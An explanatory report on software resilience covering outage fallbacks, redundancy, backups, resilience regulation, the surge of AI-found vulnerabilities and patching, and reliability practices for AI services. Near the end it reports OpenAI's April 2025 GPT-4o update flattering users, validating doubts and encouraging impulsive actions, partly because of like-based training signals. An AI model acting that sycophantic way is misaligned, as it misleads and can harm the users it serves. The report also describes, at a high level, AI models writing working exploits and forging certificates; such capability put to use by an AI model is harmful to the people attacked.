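Practicing for software failures takes time away from other work. If each of a hospital's 5,000 employees spends two hours a year practicing how to work without computers, the hospital gives up 10,000 working hours, about as many as six full-time employees work in a year.

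### Warnings that never arrive

People can start a fallback only if they know something has failed. On 13 November 2026, a faulty dosing system at a hotel in Brühl, Germany, put too much chlorine into the swimming pool. A monitoring system detected the problem and emailed warnings, but the Microsoft outage kept them from arriving. Phantasialand, the theme park that owns the hotel, confirmed this to the public broadcaster WDR (*Outlook-Störung war Grund für 15 Verletzte im Phantasialand*, 2026).

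Fifteen guests had irritated airways, and one stayed in hospital for observation, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Zu viel Chlor* (2026). The outage was only a contributing cause, since the pool would have been safe if the dosing system had worked. A security expert quoted in Origo's *15 ember rosszul lett egy szállodában* (2026) said the hotel should have had a warning that did not depend on email, such as a siren or light by the pool.

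Another weakness of the design was that the monitor sent a message only when something was wrong, so staff couldn't tell a broken email service from a safe pool. Engineers can instead have the monitor send an all-clear every ten minutes, and staff can check the pool whenever one is missing. Some of these checks would be unnecessary, and if too many were, staff might start to skip them.

### Parts that fail separately

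Dividing a shared system can limit how many services fail at once, even if it doesn't make failures rarer. Suppose 100 hospitals share a system that fails for one day a year. If they switch to ten equally unreliable systems, each serving ten hospitals, every hospital still loses its system for one day a year. But usually only ten hospitals are affected at once, so ambulances can take patients to the others.

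On 20 October 2026, a power problem at a Google data centre in London disrupted 38 of the company's cloud services. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that the outage began in a single zone, Google's term for a part of its cloud that should fail separately from the rest, and was not global. The separation therefore largely worked for Google, but it did not help customers who depended on that zone. Lloyds' and Revolut's British banking apps had trouble, and Revolut's card payments failed across Europe.

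To keep running after losing a site, a company needs enough spare capacity at its other sites to take over the lost site's work. With N equal sites, the remaining N − 1 must be able to carry the whole load, so the company has to buy extra capacity equal to 1/(N − 1) of what it normally uses.

| Number of sites | Extra capacity needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 11 | 10% |

Many small sites are cheaper than two large ones by this measure, but they give engineers more sites to run and create more connections through which a failure can spread. Microsoft's gateway had thousands of units, but the barriers between its regions still failed.

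Amazon uses a method it calls shuffle sharding to reduce how many customers a failure affects, without adding servers. Suppose that eight servers work in four fixed pairs, and that one customer's unusual requests crash every server they reach. The quarter of customers who share that pair lose service. But eight servers can form 28 different pairs. If Amazon assigns each customer one of these pairs at random, only about 1 in 28 of the other customers has the same pair and loses both servers. Another 12 in 28 lose one server and can use the other. The method works only against failures caused by one customer's requests, and a faulty update sent to all eight servers would still cut off every customer.

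### Two suppliers and one login

A second supplier gives less protection when both suppliers depend on the same component. If two services each fail 1% of the time, independently, both are down only 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. But if users reach both through the same login provider, which fails 0.5% of the time, they lose access to both services at least 0.5% of the time.

| Arrangement | Share of time with no service | Hours a year |
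|---|---|---|
| One service and its login provider | 1.5% | 131 |
| Two services, one shared login provider | 0.51% | 45 |
| Two services, each with its own login provider | 0.02% | 2 |

The second supplier still removes about two-thirds of the downtime. But after that, a better supplier makes almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining 45 hours come from the login provider.

During a Microsoft outage in November 2026, people could not log in to Worcestershire County Council's online systems for adult and children's social care in England. The systems themselves still worked, but logging in required a confirmation sent by email. *Microsoft Admits Outage Fix 'Is Not Taking as Expected'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the council gave out telephone numbers for urgent cases.

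A second supplier is most useful when it shares as little as possible with the first. In May 2024 Google accidentally deleted the cloud systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. The deletion also removed the duplicates UniSuper kept at Google. Backups held with another company helped UniSuper restore its services, but members could not see their accounts for about a week.

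An organization that keeps a second cloud provider as a backup has to pay both providers and train its staff on both systems, and its programmers have to avoid features that only one provider offers. The backup can also fail if too many customers rely on the same one. If every bank that uses one cloud provider names the same rival as its backup, that rival needs enough idle computers to take them all at once when the first provider fails.

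### Restoring from backups

The shipping company Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that control who can log in to a network and what they can use. Each kept a copy of the same records, so Maersk could restore any one from the others. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that nobody had planned for losing them all at once. When NotPetya spread through the company's network in June 2017, it disabled every domain controller except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected. The recovery team had backups of many other servers but could not rebuild the network without a domain controller.

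The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, and nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa, so an employee flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London. Jim Hagemann Snabe, then Maersk's chairman, said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. He added that shipping volumes fell by only about 20% during that time because employees did so much by hand. Maersk put its loss at $250 million to $300 million.

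The 150 copies protected Maersk against a broken machine but not against a program that could reach them all. The usual remedy is to keep at least one copy disconnected from the network, so that copy is always slightly out of date.

A backup also has to work when someone needs it. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which stores programmers' code, deleted its main database by mistake. The company then discovered that none of its five backup and copying methods was working properly. It lost only about six hours of data, because the same engineer happened to have made a copy that afternoon for another purpose. After a ransomware attack in October 2023, the British Library still had safe copies of its digital collections but nowhere to restore them, because the attackers had destroyed so many of its servers.

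Even a perfect backup takes time to copy back. An organisation with 500 terabytes of data and a connection of 10 gigabits a second needs at least four and a half days. A full rehearsal would reveal this delay and most of the other problems, but many organisations check only that the backup program finished without an error.

Recovery systems can also cause outages. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that an unintended connection between Workday's disaster-recovery system and its live databases disrupted more than 10,000 companies on 13 November 2026.

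British hospitals may soon depend even more on their backups. The government plans to ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*. The ban should make these organisations less attractive targets, but a hospital that is attacked anyway and has no working backup would have no legal way to buy back its data. Paying is also a poor substitute for a backup, as UnitedHealth found after the Change Healthcare attack.

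### Preparing for the year 2000

The largest attempt to prevent a software failure was the effort to fix the Year 2000 bug, which everyone knew the date of. To save memory, many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year. In 1999 such a program could work out the age of someone born in 1965 as 99 − 65 = 34, but in 2000 it would get 00 − 65 = −65. Programmers either widened the dates to four digits or used a cheaper method called windowing, in which the program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019. Some programs with that window failed in January 2020 because they read 20 as 1920.

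Little went wrong on the day, and people have argued ever since about whether the spending was necessary. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of it was not. Countries, schools and small businesses that had done little to prepare had few serious problems, so he thought most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. Martyn Thomas, a British computer scientist who had worked on the repairs as a consultant, argued in The Guardian in 2019 that the New Year was quiet because of that work.

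Quiggin's comparison is good evidence that many organisations checked more than they needed to. It is weaker evidence against the repairs as a whole, because the unprepared countries depended less on computers and used software that Microsoft, IBM and others had already corrected for everyone.

Waiting for software to fail before fixing it is risky when the failure is hard to notice. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, calculated the risk of Down's syndrome in pregnancy partly from the mother's age. In January 2000 it began to get the ages wrong, and it gave more than 150 women incorrect results before staff noticed in May. Waiting can be sensible for a payroll program that stops, since employees soon complain, but the Sheffield computer kept producing believable answers. Paper charts would not have helped either, because nobody knew they were needed.

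### What the laws require

Spare capacity and rehearsals cost money every year, but their benefits come rarely, so a manager under pressure to save may cut them first. New Zealand's health service decided in April 2025 to cut a third of its IT jobs. In January 2026, hospitals in the south lost important systems for most of a day, and a union blamed the cuts, according to RNZ's *Public Service Association says southern hospitals experienced major IT outage* (2026). The health service had told staff that the cause was a hardware fault. The fault might have happened without the cuts, but having fewer experts could have slowed the repair.

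Liability law does little to correct this, so European governments have started to require resilience directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and most other financial firms since January 2025. These firms must keep backups separate from their main systems, test critical systems at least once a year, and plan how they would leave an important supplier. They must report a major incident within 24 hours of discovering it.

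The Act also gives European supervisors some power over the suppliers. They had chosen 19 critical technology providers by July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). Supervisors can inspect these providers and fine them for withholding information. Supervisors can only recommend improvements, but national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using a provider that ignores the advice. A bank that runs on that provider's cloud would find it hard to comply quickly.

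The EU's NIS2 directive covers medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health and water. It requires them to manage backups, plan for recovery and check the security of their suppliers. Organisations must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. EU countries had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law, and many were late. Austria's version took effect on 1 October 2026 and covers about 4,000 organisations, according to WAM's *Austria's new cybersecurity law to take effect on Thursday* (2026). Ireland had still not complied by August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026).

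Britain still relies on regulations from 2018 that cover similar essential services and some digital ones, such as cloud computing. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill Progresses Through Parliament* explains that a new bill would extend the rules to large data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers whose failure could seriously disrupt the economy or society. The bill would cut the deadline for a first report from 72 hours to 24. Data centres and digital suppliers would have to warn customers likely to have been harmed. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the bill was not yet law at the start of December 2026, and the House of Lords was due to consider it again on 7 December.

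British financial regulators already have separate powers over companies designated as Critical Third Parties. In July 2026 they began to oversee Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which must manage risks to the services they sell to the financial sector and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). In November the Treasury added five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

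There is little evidence yet that any of these laws make outages shorter or less harmful. Google's London data centre failed three months after British oversight began, but one outage so soon afterwards is a poor test. Counts of reported incidents are also weak evidence. Financial firms reported more cyber incidents to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in October 2026 than in all but one month of the previous five years, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The high count could reflect more attacks or more thorough reporting, and it doesn't measure how quickly the firms recovered.

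Because some countries applied the NIS2 directive later than others, researchers may be able to compare how long outages at hospitals and water companies last under early and late adoption. They would need to know the length of each outage. Organisations now have to report this to their regulators, but regulators rarely publish such details.

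## Has AI made flaws easier to find than to fix?

A vulnerability stays dangerous until someone finds it and confirms that it is real, the program's maintainers learn of it and write a patch, and everyone who runs the program installs that patch. Finding vulnerabilities used to be slow enough that the later steps more or less kept up. In 2026 AI models made finding them much faster, and work piled up at the later steps.

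The best-known of these models is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic judged that nobody yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse, so it first gave the model to about 50 organisations to repair their own software, through Project Glasswing. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model built an exploit that could forge the certificates browsers use to recognise a genuine website, so a fake bank site would have looked real. The maintainers of wolfSSL have fixed the flaw, but device makers still have to pass the fix on, and owners have to install it.

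### The queue behind Mythos

Anthropic also used Mythos to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the results up to 22 May. Anthropic (2026) has since published figures as of 2 November, which include flaws found by its other models.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
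| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for this.

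By November the outside firms had not yet looked at about 31,600 candidates. They had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than Anthropic had passed on, up from about 1,300 in May, though some of these may be duplicates or already fixed. Maintainers had about 4,500 reports without a patch, three times as many as in May. They had acknowledged 71% of the reports, down from 91%.

Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the small number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a finder publishes the details. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss the patch. And maintainers were so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to slow down.

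The 90-day period no longer explains much of the delay in patching. It had run out by late August for every report made by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known patch in November.

Organisations that own their code have fixed it much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Companies using another Anthropic tool on their own programs patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Writing a patch therefore seems to be less of an obstacle than finding people who know the project and have time to check the change. OpenSSL, the library that had the Heartbleed fault, went from about 9 vulnerability reports a month to about 70. If each takes half a day to assess, a month's reports take 35 working days, which is too much for one person.

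### How serious the flaws are

Maintainers can't rely on the model's severity ratings to decide which flaws to fix first. The flaws Mythos finds are usually real, but it often rates them too severely. Reviewers checked 1,752 findings that it had rated high or critical and confirmed 91% as real vulnerabilities, but only 62% as high or critical. Help Net Security reports on 27 flaws that had reached the public catalogue by May. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, and one of the eight kept that rating.

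One of the downgraded flaws was in Temporal, a program that coordinates long-running tasks. Mythos flagged it as a way for an attacker to take control of other users' tasks. Temporal's maintainers rated its severity low because the attacker would first need a privileged internal password. A model can identify from source code what an attacker could do at a given point in the program, but it is harder for it to determine whether an attacker could reach that point.

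Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar gap a few months later. Where both ratings were public, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic's summary counted 421 patched findings but its detailed list showed only 202, and that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings. When Mythos examined curl, a widely used program for transferring data, only one of the five findings it reported turned out to be a vulnerability. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that something about the data seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

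Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but this means outsiders can't check its totals. Reviewers probably received the most promising candidates first, so the share they confirm may not apply to the rest. Even if only half of the unreviewed candidates were real, there would still be nearly 16,000 vulnerabilities among them.

### More than 100,000 flaws in a year

Published software flaws are numbered in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and the entries are called CVEs. The count for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). Epoch AI's count in *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) is slightly lower, at roughly 96,000 by that date, judging by its monthly figures. Those figures add up to about 109,300 by 5 December, compared with 47,800 in all of 2025. In February a professional association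 of incident responders had forecast about 59,000 for the year, though Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) reports that the association considered 100,000 possible.

AI is only part of the reason for the increase. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also mentions organisations clearing old backlogs, more security notices on the code-sharing site GitHub, and many open-source projects getting their first serious inspection. A CVE is dated by its publication, so a twenty-year-old flaw published in 2026 counts towards that year's total. The total therefore doesn't show that programmers became careless that year.

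The new entries don't seem to be mostly trivial. In November 2026, 46% had a high or critical rating, compared with 41% in 2025. These ratings come mainly from software vendors and other organisations that issue the entries.

The growth has slowed. The monthly total rose by more than 20% in July, August and September, by 14% in October, and by only 1% in November. That fits the view of Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux. The Register reported that he saw signs in early November that the surge in reports had peaked. But reports could peak at one well-staffed project long before they peak elsewhere. The overall count has levelled off but not fallen, with about 820 new entries per working day in both November and the first four working days of December.

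### Are attackers using the flaws?

Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws. The security company VulnCheck divides the number of flaws first known to be exploited in a given period by the number of flaws published as CVEs in that period. According to *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), this ratio fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. It had been 2.7% in late 2023.

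In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) examined 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for other flaws. Among all CVEs, attackers exploited about 200 within a month of publication, much as in the two previous years. Garrity concluded in July that the danger had been real but modest.

In later figures, the share of flaws that attackers exploit is still about 1.4%, but the number appears to have risen as the total has grown. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes VulnCheck's Josh Bressers as saying that attackers had exploited 1,363 of the year's first 100,000 CVEs. VulnCheck had counted only 495 newly exploited flaws in the first six months. If the two counts are comparable, the number rose from about 80 a month to about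 190 a month in the following four and a half months.

Attackers may also be exploiting flaws sooner. Garrity found that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. Part of the drop in the median may be due to the growing number of published flaws. When many more flaws are new, the exploited ones tend to be newer too, even if attackers work no faster.

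There is stronger evidence that attackers could become faster. In an Anthropic test, Mythos tried to turn 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits and succeeded in 72% of 250 attempts, while an earlier model succeeded in fewer than 1%. The test left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer. Anthropic also turned a known Linux flaw into an exploit that gave full control of the machine, in less than a day and for under $2,000. Attackers can locate a flaw by comparing the software before and after a patch, so once a patch is released, users need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw.

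### Did hurried patches cause the November outages?

Microsoft's email service, the FAA's network and several other large systems failed within about a week in November 2026. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, blamed pressure to patch huge numbers of AI-discovered flaws at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, also pointed to patching. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, said she suspected the same cause.

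The best evidence that AI has made flaws easier to find than to fix comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), whose internal classified network went down on 17 November. In October, AI helped uncover two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. American agencies told organisations to patch at once or take the affected systems offline. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several sources who connected the outage to this patching, and Clayton said publicly that some of the NSA's systems had not come back up properly after being patched. The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance.

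The two largest outages fit the claim poorly. Microsoft rolled out its faulty July fix over several weeks, so it did not rush the fix. The company said that the outage was unrelated to "cyber or AI" and began with an upgrade to network capacity, according to IBTimes Australia. Its final report also ruled out the use of AI tools, El Cronista notes. Head Topics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott* reports that Microsoft did not answer when the Associated Press asked what the July fix was meant to do, so it may still have had a security purpose.

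The FAA's router installation was part of a long modernisation programme. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that a preliminary analysis attributed the ground stop to a bad installation and configuration. Forcing the installation through was hasty, but nobody has connected it to an urgent security flaw.

| Outage | Reported cause | Link to urgent security patching |
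|---|---|---|
| NSA | Systems that did not restart after PHP patches | Likely |
| Microsoft 365 | A defect in a fix from July | None shown, and the rollout was slow |
| FAA | A bad router installation | None shown |
| Apple | An internal update | Unknown |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | Unknown |
| Marriott | A technical issue with sign-ins | Unknown |
| United Airlines | None given | Unknown |

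T.J. Marlin, who runs a security company, argued that so many failures in one week were too improbable to be a coincidence. That depends on how often such failures normally happen. If large organisations suffer an average of one newsworthy outage a week, at random, there is about a 3% chance that at least one week in a year will have six or more. If they average two a week, the chance is 58%. Nobody has established which average is closer to the truth, and reporters cover smaller outages more readily after a big one. Clayton told Congress that he had seen no sign that the outages were related. His point about patching could still be right, since separate organisations can each break something while installing different patches.

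### Install now or test first?

As the number of patches grows, organizations face a harder choice between installing them quickly and testing them thoroughly. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to the security company Qualys. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with flaws that Mythos had found. If a team receives five times as many patches but has the same number of testers, it can keep up only by spending a fifth as long on each.

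Suppose a hospital can install a patch today or test it for a week first. Without testing, there is a 1% chance that the patch causes an outage costing $100,000. Testing lowers the chance to 0.2%, so it saves an average of $800. A break-in through the flaw that the patch fixes would cost $5 million, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during that week is below 0.016%, or 1 in 6,250.

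| Situation | Chance of a break-in during the week | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known attacks | 1 in 100,000 | $50 | Test first |
| Attackers already exploiting the flaw | 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | Install now |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one deadline for every patch makes little sense. Attackers never exploit most flaws, so patching those can be riskier than leaving them alone, but even a week is too long to wait to patch the few that attackers are already using.

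A hospital also has options between these two. It can install the patch in stages over a few hours, which would catch a patch that crashes machines immediately but not a defect that takes months to appear. Or it can disconnect the vulnerable system from the internet while it tests the patch, if it can manage without the connection.

### More code than anyone reviews

AI is also writing a growing share of new software, which brings new flaws. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021) tested GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, in situations where security mistakes are common, and found that about 40% of Copilot's 1,689 programs were vulnerable. Veracode, which sells security testing, gave 80 coding tasks to more than 100 models for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* and found a security flaw in 45% of the results. Newer models wrote working code more often, but their code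 was hardly more secure.

CodeRabbit's *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* (2025) examined 470 proposed changes to open-source programs and found an average of 10.8 problems per change in those written with AI, compared with 6.5 in the others. CodeRabbit sells an AI code reviewer, and it could not be sure that the other changes were written without AI.

Reviewers have trouble keeping up with the volume. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring programmers' work, analysed data on more than 10,000 developers in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more changes, and their reviews took 91% longer. If the CodeRabbit and Faros figures applied to the same team, about 3.3 times as many problems would reach its reviewers.

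All these tests involved models from 2025 or earlier, and later models are far more capable, so the flaw rates are probably out of date. But whatever the current rate, a team that doubles its output has to halve its flaws per line to avoid adding more flaws than before. AI can help by searching new code for flaws before release. This avoids most of the queue, because programmers can fix a flaw before anyone has to report it or install a patch.

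### What governments have done

CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, has replaced its fixed patching deadlines for federal agencies with a directive, BOD 26-04, that ranks flaws by risk. Since 2021 it had usually given agencies two or three weeks to fix any flaw on its list of those being exploited. Now, according to Garrity, they may have as little as three days, depending on whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether attackers can automate the attack, how much control it gives them and whether the system is exposed to the public. This is roughly the calculation in the hospital example. It takes more judgement than a fixed deadline, and agencies have to know which of their systems are exposed.

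The United States has a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities called Gold Eagle. A clearinghouse collects findings from many sources so it can merge duplicates and pass on the urgent ones first. That could help with confirming and reporting flaws, but volunteers would still have no more time to write patches. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations in May to prepare for a wave of patches. Anthropic is working with the Open Source Security Foundation to help maintainers sort through the reports they receive.

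Spending more on finding flaws would probably lengthen the backlog of unfixed ones. In a July survey by the software company Echo of more than 80 American security leaders, 37% said their biggest obstacle in securing the software they buy was detecting more flaws than they could fix. Only 11% planned to spend next on more detection.

### Who gains, and for how long?

AI could eventually help defenders more than attackers, because two AI models searching the same code are likely to find many of the same flaws. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. If a defender's scan finds 80% of what an attacker's model would find, and everyone installs the patches, the attacker has only a fifth as many flaws to use. Ross Anderson argued that a defender would probably miss the one fault an attacker had found, but he assumed that each side searches at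 random.

How soon this happens depends on who has to install the patch. The maker of a browser or a cloud service can find a flaw, fix it and update nearly every copy within days or weeks, so defenders may already be ahead there. Open-source projects will take longer. Between May and November, maintainers patched about three of Anthropic's findings a day. At that rate, clearing the 4,500 reports without a known patch would take almost four years, even if Anthropic sent no more. Many shops and small water companies run controllers that nobody updates, like the refrigeration units that attackers took over in France. Attackers will keep the advantage there until the owners replace or disconnect the equipment.

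### A weakness without a patch

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. The companies told the US government first. They wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards, which were designed to withstand quantum computers.

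The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common standard in online finance.

Heartbleed was a mistake in one program, and a few lines of code corrected it. A weakness in an algorithm affects every program that uses it, even those that implement it perfectly. Fixing the problem means switching to a different algorithm, which two computers can do only if both support the new one. Some devices have the old algorithm built into their chips. Researchers published a serious weakness in the SHA-1 algorithm in 2005, but the main browsers kept accepting website certificates based on it until about 2017.

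Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move. The federal government had planned to complete its migration by 2035.

An eavesdropper can also copy encrypted messages today and read them once a method of breaking the encryption exists. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for x years, the migration takes y years, and attackers will be able to break the encryption in z years, some secrets will leak whenever

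x + y > z

A hospital that needs to keep its records secret for 30 years and takes five years to migrate to new encryption is safe only if the old encryption lasts another 35 years. Migrating faster shortens that five-year period, but it doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied.

Keeping the findings secret gives defenders some time, though nobody can say how much. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The joint statement announced no pause, but the companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) supports careful disclosure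 but opposes slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories may make the same discoveries. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too.

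## Which practices of reliability engineering carry over to AI?

The AI models that search code for flaws are software services. Like email, they run on servers and depend on gateways and settings files, and their makers change them often. AI companies have therefore borrowed many practices from the engineers who keep other services running. Most of these practices help, but several rely on failures being easy to recognise, and a fluent wrong answer is often harder to recognise than a crashed server.

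### Error budgets

A target of 99.9% availability allows a service to be down 0.1% of the time, which is 43 minutes in 30 days. Engineers at Google call this allowance the error budget, and their rule is that a team may release new features while some of it is left. Once the budget is used up, the team makes only repairs until the next period. The rule lets people who want to release quickly and people who have to clean up afterwards settle their argument in advance.

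One bad day can use up the budget for years, as Microsoft's outage of 23 hours and 50 minutes in November 2026 did.

| Target | Failure allowed per year | Years of budget the outage used |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 8 hours 46 minutes | 2.7 |
| 99.97% | 2 hours 38 minutes | 9 |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 27 |

Charles Lamanna's phrase "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures" probably refers to an error budget with a reliability target near 99.97%. Taken literally, the rule against making changes once the budget is spent would then block all changes for a decade, including those meant to prevent another outage. Error budgets work well for controlling frequent small failures but give little guidance about rare large ones.

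An AI service also needs a different definition of failure. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its public status page, records an incident in which Claude kept answering but some of the answers were worse than usual. An error budget that counted only downtime would not have included this incident.

Anthropic could have counted requests instead. Starting on 5 August, one of the faults behind that incident sent 0.8% of the requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). If each of those requests had counted as a failure, the 30-day error budget for a 99.9% target would have run out in under four days. Anthropic opened its investigation in late August.

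Counting wrong answers is harder, because models give some wrong answers even when nothing is broken. Suppose a model normally gets 5% of its answers wrong and a fault raises this to 5.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a company would need to grade about 12,500 answers given before the fault and another 12,500 given after it. Grading them is cheap when a program can do it, but very expensive when it requires a doctor.

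What counts as a failure should therefore depend on the task. For an AI that issues refunds, a failure can be a refund of the wrong amount, which a program can count. For one that gives medical advice, the operator may have to estimate the failure rate from a graded sample of answers. Serious errors also need a separate error budget, because a leaked medical record should count for more than a clumsy sentence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting the severity of errors, keeping the different measures separate, and setting the minimum acceptable results before testing begins.

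### Staged rollout and rollback

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, it used a staged rollout and then a rollback, but only the rollback worked.

The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before release.

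| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Aimed mostly at harm by malicious users, with no test for sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |

OpenAI had to choose between the favourable numbers and the experts' unease, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

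The trial with a few users was in effect a staged rollout. It failed to catch the sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery, so the fault made the results look better. A rollout judged this way could have reached 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and passed at each stage. Training had a similar weakness. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model, and it believes this helped weaken the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

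The rollout was also too quick for people to notice a change in the model's personality before it finished. It began on Thursday 24 April and ended the next day, but OpenAI was not sure of the problem until Sunday. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started a rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it still had the earlier version of the model, whereas Microsoft had no quick way to undo a change from July.

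OpenAI has since promised to block a release if the model behaves badly, even when user trials look good, to test for sycophancy, and to let volunteers try some versions early. These are sensible fixes for this fault, but the next one may be in a trait that nobody has a test for, which is a reason to take testers' vague unease seriously.

A rollback can't take back advice that someone has already followed. This limit matters more for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps by using software tools. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using an AI model to read and label each run. Restoring the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent can also cause a new failure, such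 as repeating a payment that has already gone through.

### Incident reviews

After an outage, many software companies publish a review that explains what happened and what they will change. The review aims to find the weaknesses that let a mistake through, so a good one spends little time on who made the mistake. OpenAI's second account of the GPT-4o episode reminded the programmer Simon Willison (2025) of a good outage review, except that the fault was in the model's personality.

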